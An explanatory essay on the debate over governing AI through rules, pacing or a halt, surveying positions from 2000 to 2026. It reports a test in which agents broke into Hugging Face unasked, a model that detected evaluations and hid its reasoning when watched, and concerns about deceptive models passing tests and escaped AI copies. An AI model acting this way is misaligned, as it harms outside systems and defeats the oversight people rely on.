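# Whether AI can be governed without halting its development

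## What the dispute is about

AI governance is the collection of norms, promises and laws that people use to try to steer how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the current argument in the field is between people who think ethical norms and regulation can shape AI while companies keep developing it and people who think development has to stop, at least until someone can show that the next systems will be safe. Since September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies have backed slowing development without stopping it.

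### Some terms

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set those numbers by training the model rather than by hand. They run it on enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the numbers until the outputs improve. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest reached so far. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but is far behind the frontier today. Many current models also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer by themselves.

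Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. It matters here because it is measurable. Nobody can state a model's capability before the model exists, but a developer can estimate how many calculations its training will take. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, argued that a halt could apply to training runs above some compute threshold, because most researchers regarded a run's total computation as a good proxy for the power of the resulting model. The proxy is rough, since better methods produce more capable models with the same compute.

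Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A system can be very capable but badly aligned. In July 2026, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, stressed that nobody had asked the agents to attack their targets, which had nothing to do with the task. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) treats the episode as a warning to the whole industry.

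Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, in a repeating cycle. Whether it has begun depends on the definition. Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that models already write most of the code at major AI companies, and by September he thought the cycle was starting across the industry. The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* uses the term only for a feedback loop that runs without human intervention. So a demand to halt recursive self-improvement could interrupt everyday work at large AI companies, or it could forbid only a fully automatic loop. Some people fear and others hope that the process will end in superintelligence, AI that would far outperform all humans at essentially every cognitive task.

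### From norms to bans

Ethical norms are among the mildest measures available. They are standards of conduct that a profession, a company or public opinion upholds without the force of law. In 2024 a group of prominent AI scientists argued in an open letter that engineers should have norms like those for doctors or lawyers, Fortune (2024) reported. Matching those professions would take more than norms, because a doctor or lawyer who breaks the profession's rules can lose the right to practise, and no body has that power over AI engineers.

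A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company has no legal duty to keep. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies and President Donald Trump signed one, an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Regulation means binding rules that a state or the European Union makes, with a penalty for breaking them. Some rules govern how AI is used. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants countries to resolve that machines will never take life-and-death decisions, according to Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. A law to that effect would restrict what armies do with AI, but not the training of models. Other rules govern development and bind the company that builds a model, whoever uses it later. An example would be a legal duty to test each new model for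 dangerous abilities.

Licensing requires a company to get an authority's approval before it starts, whereas ordinary rules let it go ahead without approval as long as it follows them.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who expects progress under pacing to stay rapid but to be "slower than it otherwise could be". "Halt" here covers any measure that stops development. A pause is a halt meant to be short, with a set end or a set condition for resuming. A moratorium lasts until stated conditions are met, and a ban has no planned end.

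This ordering is approximate. A licensing authority that rejects every application has imposed a ban in practice, and a pacing agreement that companies can leave at will may restrain them less than a modest law with heavy fines.

### One word, several proposals

Public debate does not keep to these definitions. In his report on the 2023 open letter, Kahn (2023) called the six-month request both a "pause" and a "moratorium". The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence uses the word "prohibition", but Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) called it a "ban" in the headline, and the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called it a "moratorium". "Moratorium" fits best because the statement sets conditions for lifting the prohibition.

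It helps to ask of any proposal what would stop, who would stop it, for how long, and what would end the stop.

A halt can apply to research, training, release or use. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Amodei wants the capabilities themselves to improve more slowly. The two approaches differ greatly because a company that only delays release can still use its strongest model internally to build the next one.

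"Regulate" has just as wide a range of meanings. OpenAI has asked for a US federal framework with common testing requirements, independent assessment and incident reporting. The Future of Life Institute asked in September 2023 for licences that companies would need before deploying powerful systems. Its president later called in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) for licences before development as well as before release. A company would then need permission to train a system, which the earlier proposal left it free to do as long as it did not release the result.

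People who favour slowing down disagree about whether governments should require it. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, supports Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to slow down but opposes any regulation that would force them to. Amodei wants governments to require other companies to match his commitments.

Proposals to halt AI development tend to be vaguest about how long the halt would last and what would end it. A condition such as scientific consensus doesn't specify a date or who decides whether it has been met. People can therefore support the same proposal while expecting agreement on safety within two years or never, which in practice is the difference between asking for a pause and asking for a ban.

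### From Bill Joy to the calls for pacing

The argument is older than the current technology. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines on the scale of molecules) and intelligent robots, because the products of all three might copy themselves and spread. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. This would stop work at the research stage, earlier than almost any AI proposal since. He thought relinquishment would need both verification of the kind used for biological weapons and an ethical code of conduct for scientists and engineers, like the Hippocratic oath.

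Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, answered him in essays and then in the book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He rejected giving up whole fields but accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a guideline that nanotechnologists should not build physical devices able to replicate on their own in the natural environment. He wanted professional ethics, regulatory oversight and investment in defences alongside these limits. Many of today's participants are still divided between giving up whole fields and setting narrow limits, though a good number would now apply such limits to some part of AI development.

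The dispute reached a wide public in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols strict enough that systems following them would be safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

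The request was narrower than many people took it to be. It did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market, and the institute said only a very small group of developers could train the systems it did cover. The letter also listed rules to develop in parallel, including new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits and liability for harm. Its authors saw a pause as a way to get regulation, and they pointed to the 1970s halt on recombinant DNA experiments as a precedent.

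More than 1,100 people had signed when the news broke, and the institute's tally later reached 31,810. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the physicist John Hopfield, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Steve Wozniak of Apple, and Musk. The institute's list of prominent names includes three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but not the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind.

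No major laboratory paused. CyberScoop reported that leading technology companies did not heed the request, and a year on Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that they had if anything sped up. He did credit the year with a burst of government activity, including a US executive order on safety testing, the first international AI safety summit and the European Parliament's vote for the EU's AI Act. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so a six-month stop to that project might have had little effect on the company. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, complained in *Time* that the letter asked for too little, and argued for a halt with no end date.

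In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed its earlier text with a much shorter one, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and the public strongly supports the project. The statement drops the earlier text's six-month time limit and its reference to an existing model. The prohibition would cover a kind of system that companies have announced as a goal, but the statement does not specify how close to it a developer may come. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

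In September 2026 the pressure to slow down came from inside the industry. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, publicly accused his former employers of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Days later Amodei published a three-step plan, citing faster progress and the Hugging Face break-in. It called for independent evaluators working inside each frontier company, coordinated standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible to build (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

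### Where companies and governments stand

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's September plan in outline. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to leaving it to a few companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined to join a coordinated slowdown, arguing that each lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to go at a safe speed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies much of the industry's chips, sees no need for new laws.

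The US government's position is closer to Huang's. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global governance. The White House accord followed within a week. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

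Other governments want more. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its 22 initial backers, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and South Africa, asked for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation, and a possible UN institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The statement is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not back it at launch (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

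Some countries absent from that list still supported rules. Two days later, Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards through the G20, and his French counterpart compared the task to regulating the atom (Business Standard's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). In November, France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks (*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026)).

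China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported each country's freedom to choose its own AI technology, promoted open-source models, and warned against blocs that force other countries to take sides. None of these governments asked for a general halt.

Several people and organisations fit more than one row of the table. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, organised the 2025 statement and campaigns for licensing.

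| Position | What it would mean | Who holds it now |
|---|---|---|
| Press ahead, with companies responsible for safety | Internal checks and voluntary commitments | US government; Zuckerberg; Huang |
| National choice of technology | Open-source models, no exclusive blocs | Chinese government |
| Common rules while development continues | Testing, independent evaluation, incident reporting | Britain; France; Finland, Norway, Germany, Canada and other backers of the September call |
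| Pacing | Slower growth in capability, with outside evaluators | Amodei; Altman; Hassabis; Musk, with stress on release; Nadella, with reservations; Guterres, who speaks of "responsible pacing" |
| Licensing with a partial halt | Approval before development and release; no recursive self-improvement | Future of Life Institute |
| Moratorium on superintelligence | No development until scientific consensus and public support exist | Hinton and other signatories of the 2025 statement |
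| Halt with no end date | No training of more powerful models, worldwide | Yudkowsky |

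## The case for rules without a halt

People who want rules but no halt usually assume that the risk from AI isn't fixed. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that developers and governments can change the chance of disaster through the way they build and supervise the systems, whereas some people picture AI development as a roll of dice with fixed odds. If he is right, stopping is only one way to make AI safer, and its drawbacks have to be weighed against those of the others. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that the odds can be changed more than he argues for it. Zvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models, but that leaves open whether they would work on much more capable ones.

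Six arguments against a halt recur in the debate. Several of the people who make them want AI to slow down all the same.

### Delay costs lives

The Silicon Valley investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a manifesto, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* presents the line as the endpoint of the view that hesitation itself causes deaths. The claim holds only if more capable AI would prevent many deaths, today's models cannot do the same work, and a halt would delay the benefits by roughly its own length.

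Amodei makes a more personal version of the case. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A patient who has one of those diseases now could miss the treatment because of a two-year halt. Amodei accepts this but still wants to slow down, because he thinks building AI too fast is reckless.

Andreessen's "any" is too strong, because a slowdown that prevented a catastrophe would save lives. His argument needs estimates of the harm from slowing down and from not slowing down. Altman told Politico in October 2026 that the world should accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits, but did not elaborate. Senator Bernie Sanders asked him which ones he meant, and suggested mass unemployment, a surveillance state and extinction, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Asks Altman What 'Bad Things'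 World Should Accept for AI*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate how much delay would be worthwhile.

In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, the podcast host Rodriguez (2026) doubts that today's models are such a poor substitute for more powerful ones. She points out that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people would still have ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which businesses and scientists have barely begun to exploit. On her account, a halt would forgo only the benefits that more powerful models would add beyond full use of the current ones. This is a good answer to someone who opposes a halt of a year or two, but it gets weaker as the halt gets longer, because people would eventually run out of new uses for old models.

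### Safety researchers need capable models

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. In his September 2026 essay, he wrote that studying their alignment to protect people from later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument assumes that alignment research is mainly experimental and that the failures that matter appear only in capable systems. If both are true, researchers would have nothing useful to examine during a halt that came before those failures appeared.

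The AI researcher Nora Belrose had made a similar point in a 2023 debate among people who worry about AI risk, arguing that theorising before interesting AI systems existed had led the field into dead ends. Another participant, Daniel Filan, objected that the early theorists got some things right. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, judges that a few of the early theorists' practical guesses were right but most now look outdated.

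Amodei's own reasoning now supports slowing down. He calls current models an almost endless source of insight into how AI goes wrong, and believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would spend the time on operational excellence, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The need for capable models was a reason to keep going in 2023, but Amodei thinks that need has largely been met.

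The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is less sure that it is time to pause. On 3 September, in *Pause AI Development NOW*, Senator Sanders (2026) quoted Patel's description of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Sanders wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. Patel replied that pausing immediately would increase the risk of an AI takeover (Tech Times UK, *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'*, 2026). "Pause to do what?" he asked. He would support a pause just before AI systems begin to improve their successors explosively, if developers used it to ensure those systems were well monitored, robustly aligned and capable enough to align the next generation.

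Alexander calls this kind of stop a surgical pause. If careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones, they should continue until their models are just short of dangerous capability, then pause for slightly less than two years. This gives them the best models to study and still keeps them ahead. But they may not know how close they are to dangerous capability or how long their lead is, so a developer that waits for the perfect moment to pause can easily miss it.

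Paul Christiano co-invented a standard method of training chatbots and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) answers Patel's question by proposing to slow down now to build the security, governance and risk management that would let people stop later. Today, a company that found its newest model too dangerous to release might not be able to protect it from thieves, so a late pause could hand the model to somebody worse. Zvi's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that Christiano would hold back algorithmic progress at the frontier, meaning better methods of building AI, until security and alignment are ready. He puts the chance of disaster at about 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

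Much of that preparation, such as protecting a data centre from spies, does not require a stronger model. Existing models also have unsolved problems. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model could detect around half the time that evaluators were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argue for preparing for a slowdown without yet committing to one. They favour steps that would make pacing possible if needed, and that would have few downsides even if fears about self-improvement prove overblown.

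### What builds up during a halt

A halt on training would not by itself stop factories from making chips. Astral Codex Ten calls the result a compute overhang, in which hardware keeps improving while models stand still, and developers use all of it at once when the halt ends. Gradual progress looks safer because developers can find faults in each model before they build a much stronger one.

Suppose the compute available to a leading developer doubles every six months. Over a two-year halt it would double four times, leaving the developer with 16 times as much. Without the halt, the developer could have trained models with 2, 4, 8 and then 16 times the original compute, with six months to test each one. After the halt, it can go straight to 16 times the original compute in a single step. A six-month halt, the length the 2023 open letter asked for, would allow a step to twice the original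 compute.

The figure of 16 depends on compute growing as fast during the halt as before it. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid growth in AI depends on investment, and that a pause would scare investors away and leave only the slower long-run improvement in chips. If compute then doubled every two years, the same halt would end with twice as much compute, not 16 times as much. wolajacy offers this as a reason not to pause, but it undermines the worry about overhang, because a halt that frightens off investment leaves little extra hardware at the end. Rodriguez's point about the usefulness of today's models, however, implies that the more useful they remain during a halt, the larger the overhang is likely to be, since companies that earn money from them have a reason to keep building data centres.

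The danger also depends on how the halt ends. A government could raise the limit on training runs in stages. Suppose the limit doubled every three months after the two-year halt, while the total stock of compute kept doubling every six months. The limit would gain two doublings a year on the stock, so it would close the gap of four doublings in two years. Progress over those two years would be twice as fast as before the halt, but it would not come in a single leap. Governments would still have to enforce the limit throughout, against companies that owned far more compute than they were allowed to use.

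The gain in capability from 16 times the compute is harder to estimate. Engineers would need time to learn to train at the new scale, and a model trained with 16 times the compute is not 16 times as capable in any obvious sense. But methods may also improve during the halt. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given result every year, two years of progress would multiply the effective increase by 4, to 64 times. Once models do AI research themselves, a developer could also run about 16 times as many copies of its automated researchers on the day the halt ended. This prospect makes Patel's warning that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during a pause more serious than it was in 2023.

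These are reasons to avoid a short pause without a plan, and to settle the conditions for ending a long pause before it begins. If researchers learned in two years how to control much stronger systems, even a large jump in capability might be safer than gradual progress without that knowledge.

### Who would take the lead

A company or country that stops may be overtaken by one that does not. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, summed up the risk to companies in September 2026 with the slogan "You can't do safety from second place". *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) lists the slogan among the references for an interview on the subject. Astral Codex Ten argues that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a badly enforced one penalises them. Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to join laboratories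 in countries without a pause, perhaps by working remotely, and some companies to set up illegal projects.

Governments make the same argument about China. Vice President J.D. Vance told the Paris AI summit in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and warned that authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. According to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected even Amodei's pacing plan, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

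The law professor Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that a country that drops its safety rules to win is assuming that its lead will last, that the rules were slowing it down enough to matter, and that arriving first will bring more security than hasty deployment destroys. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. On a popular site where users compare chatbots, the best US model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024 the gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure, but published research, cheaper training methods and researchers who changed jobs all helped rivals catch up. Abiri also thinks that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that unregulated speed gives adversaries dangerous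 tools.

Those measurements are old for this field. In September 2026 Alberto described a frontier dominated by two American companies, with China too far behind to threaten them. Abiri's reply also offers only limited support for a halt, because it is aimed at people who would give up rules to win a race. Short leads are a good reason not to sacrifice safety rules for speed, but they don't justify stopping alone. If a rival can close the gap in a year, a country that stops alone for two years loses its lead in the first and falls behind in the second.

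A halt that all the leading countries observed would avoid this problem, provided they could verify it, but they do not trust one another much. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. As for the slogan about second place, Zvi reports that Amodei himself concedes that a company in that position can set a good example.

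### Harms that already exist

Within days of the 2023 open letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply. Their 2021 paper, "Stochastic Parrots", had warned about large language models and compared them to parrots that string words together without understanding. They thought the letter's imagined apocalypse distracted people from harms that were already happening: companies exploited workers, took data on a vast scale, filled the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrated power in a few hands. In their view, people and corporations caused these harms, so governments should regulate what companies do. They wanted companies to document their training data and tell the public when it was looking at machine-made material.

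Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, has since argued that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers translation software, programs that predict the shapes of proteins, and programs that purport to tell from a photograph whether somebody is a criminal. Her last example points to a weakness in any halt at the frontier. Such programs do not need a frontier model, so stopping the largest training runs would leave them in use.

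Some critics go further and deny that there is anything for a halt to prevent. In the interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk asks Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur, about the Hugging Face attack. Kaplan does not doubt that AI is powerful, but he considers extinction by AI a risk invented by science fiction, about as pressing as an alien landing.

Events in 2026 suggest that a campaign for a halt need not take attention from present harms. In March Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban the construction of data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation, using a halt as leverage to get rules. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* doubted in April that opponents of data centres, parents worried about chatbots and people who fear extinction could form a coalition, partly because some of them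 regarded talk of extinction as industry hype. By September the writer Jasmine Sun thought these groups had come together. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* she describes how public anger about data centres merged with fear of misaligned agents after the Hugging Face attack.

One can also share the sceptics' view of extinction and still want a pause. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, worries relatively little about extinction but a good deal about a handful of companies wielding extremely powerful AI. He told Shapira, in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, that he supports both a pause and regulation. He would even halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* ridicules the idea that current chatbots could kill anyone, but accuses industry insiders of hurrying the public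 past the question of whether to build AI at all.

Critics who treat AI as mere autocomplete also risk leaving decisions about its future to others. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that much of the political left has done this by dismissing the technology's capabilities. Bender and her colleagues are still right that people harmed by systems already in use need rules on those systems, whether or not the next training run goes ahead.

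### Getting out of a halt

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, argued in the 2023 debate that a temporary halt might last much longer than its supporters intended. Astral Codex Ten reports that his examples include a moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests that became a lasting ban, and regulation so strict that nuclear plant construction nearly stopped for decades. A halt to AI development could drag on too. If a government promises to lift the halt once developers prove their systems safe, it may wait for ever, because even a deceptive model could pass every test. And if compute builds up during the halt, restarting will look more dangerous each year.

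Enforcement would get harder at the same time. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given model every year, and the price of compute halves every two years. After ten years, a training run that once cost $1 billion would cost about $30,000. A halt would probably slow those trends, but it would have to keep slowing them to remain enforceable. Governments can watch a few enormous data centres, but watching every office with a rack of computers would require surveillance that most people would find intolerable. Barnett therefore thought an indefinite halt would probably either collapse and release the overhang, or require ever harsher international pressure to sustain. He was willing to consider licensing instead.

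In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) finds it hard to understand the fear that AI development, once halted, would never restart. She compares it to a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will remember it. She suspects that those who worry about a permanent halt trust present society far more than future society and would sacrifice a great deal to let present society decide. She also thinks the stakes of too much regulation are tiny compared with those of too little.

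Grace has a good reply to the idea that humanity would lose interest in AI. Barnett's examples are harder to dismiss, because in those cases people still knew what they were giving up. Alexander adds the example that California has effectively stopped building houses without becoming a police state, although plenty of people want houses. He considers fears of a world dictatorship silly. Ambitious treaties usually fail because countries don't sign or obey them, he argues, and voters would turn against a ban once it reached their gaming computers.

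People's views on how much a very long halt would matter depend on what they expect to happen with and without AI. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In 2023 Alexander estimated about a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world, and a more than 50% chance of catastrophe or severe decline within a century without AI. He still thought that short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot. A law that expires on a fixed date unless legislators renew it could address Barnett's worry, because development would resume by default.

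### Reforming institutions while AI advances

The six arguments object to a halt but don't propose a programme. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) propose one in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. The essay builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by two of them, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. That earlier essay compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species.

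They sort opinions on a chart with two axes. The vertical axis measures how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society, and the horizontal axis measures how seriously they take bottlenecks, the slow human and organisational steps between a new capability and its effects. The chief executives who expect a century of progress in a few years score high on the first and low on the second. The three researchers point out that many of the industry's fiercest critics score the same way, and concentrate on slowing the growth of capability because they too expect it to override everything else. People who treat existing professions and organisations as fixed, and want technology to fit around them, score low on the first and high on the second. Kapoor and colleagues want more work that takes both seriously.

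Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An enthusiast predicts that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years, however quickly a computer finds promising drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the bottleneck and ask how to ease it, for instance by removing barriers to testing drugs in computer simulations or by rethinking regulators' procedures. This bears on Andreessen's claim about lives, because if trials hold up new treatments, delaying frontier AI by a year may delay cures by much less than a year, and speeding up trials could save more people than speeding up AI development.

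They write that slower change can provide valuable time to shape a technology's effects, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. Their examples are bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

They want safety efforts to centre on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whichever model causes it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so neither aligning particular models nor trying to restrict who has them will be enough. A hospital with well-defended computers, for example, is safer against every attacker, including one whose model has no safeguards. They regard alignment as one defence among several, and resilience as the most neglected.

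They are confident that there will be time for this partly because they have doubts about recursive self-improvement. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In the first results from their own tests, agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the tests as models improve. Christiano expects AI to automate AI research soon, as he thinks it has already done in mathematics. The two sides could agree about mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and still disagree about AI research, where only some of the work is easy to check. A program can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, but deciding which questions are worth asking is much harder to score.

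The more serious difficulty is that harm may not have to pass through the bottlenecks that slow down benefits. A new medicine needs trials, approval and doctors who will prescribe it, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed nobody's approval. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is roughly right about the timing, defences that depend on reforming slow institutions could arrive too late. Kapoor and colleagues' programme would then need the extra time that they agree a slowdown can provide, and somebody with the authority to impose one.

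## The case that rules need the power to stop development

Many people who distrust proposals to regulate AI without halting its development think a government has little control over a project it cannot stop. Their reasons range from a general theory about new technologies to doubts about how anyone would test a particular model.

### The dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge observed that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them while they can still change the technology, which seldom happens. Early on, change is easy but the harms are hard to foresee, and by the time the harms are obvious, control has become "costly and slow". Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to alter how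 people built and used cars, but nobody could predict air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. Later everyone knew about these harms, but so many other technologies depended on the car that it was hard to change.

Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and concentrated on keeping technologies easy to change. His dilemma can sound like an argument for stopping early or for giving up, but he drew neither conclusion. He called a decision corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and then undo it at little cost. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and preferring small units with low fixed costs. He distrusted projects with long lead times, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle. He also warned that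 competition between firms or countries narrows the options, because rivals perfect one approach instead of exploring others.

Frontier AI has most of these features. Companies train models in enormous data centres full of specialised chips, and they compete to build stronger versions of much the same kind of system.

Some steps in AI development are still easy to reverse. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or that a spy has copied, or make a published training method secret again. The AI researcher David Krueger points out in an online comment that people could not stop an escaped AI system unless they found or contained every copy. Collingridge's advice therefore supports a power to block particular steps, such as releasing a model for download or training one on poorly protected computers,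 more clearly than it supports a general halt.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can estimate how much is worth buying while a technology is new. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes. But he thinks that with most technologies, people can predict some harms with some confidence. That seems true of AI in 2026. Agents have already broken into other companies' computers, so the case for better containment rests on evidence, but the cost of a long halt is still largely guesswork. A halt may also be hard to undo, as Barnett feared.

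### Rules that arrive late

Law tends to lag behind technology, which legal scholars call the "pacing problem" (unrelated to pacing in Amodei's sense). *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats this lag as a structural weakness of legal institutions that worsens Collingridge's dilemma.

According to a rough timetable in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, writing a US federal rule routinely takes 12 to 24 months, after which companies can sue and a single judge can freeze the rule. If a leading developer's compute doubled every six months, as in the earlier example, it would grow 4 to 16 times while officials drafted the rule. Congress may have to pass a statute first. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill would need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House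 to override a veto by a president who opposes binding AI rules.

The usual answer is that legislators can leave the details to an agency. Amodei's proposed law would bar a company from using a much more capable new model to improve its successors until a waiting period had passed. The period would start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially without going back to Congress.

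Delegation helps only once a law exists, but a halt also requires a law, and Sanders's proposed ban would need the same votes and face the same veto. A ban might need less updating afterwards, but this advantage is smaller than the complaint about slow lawmaking suggests. Whether a company may proceed while officials decide probably matters more. Every government delay helps a company that may proceed until somebody objects, but holds up one that must wait for approval, even if its model turns out to be harmless.

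### Showing that a model is safe

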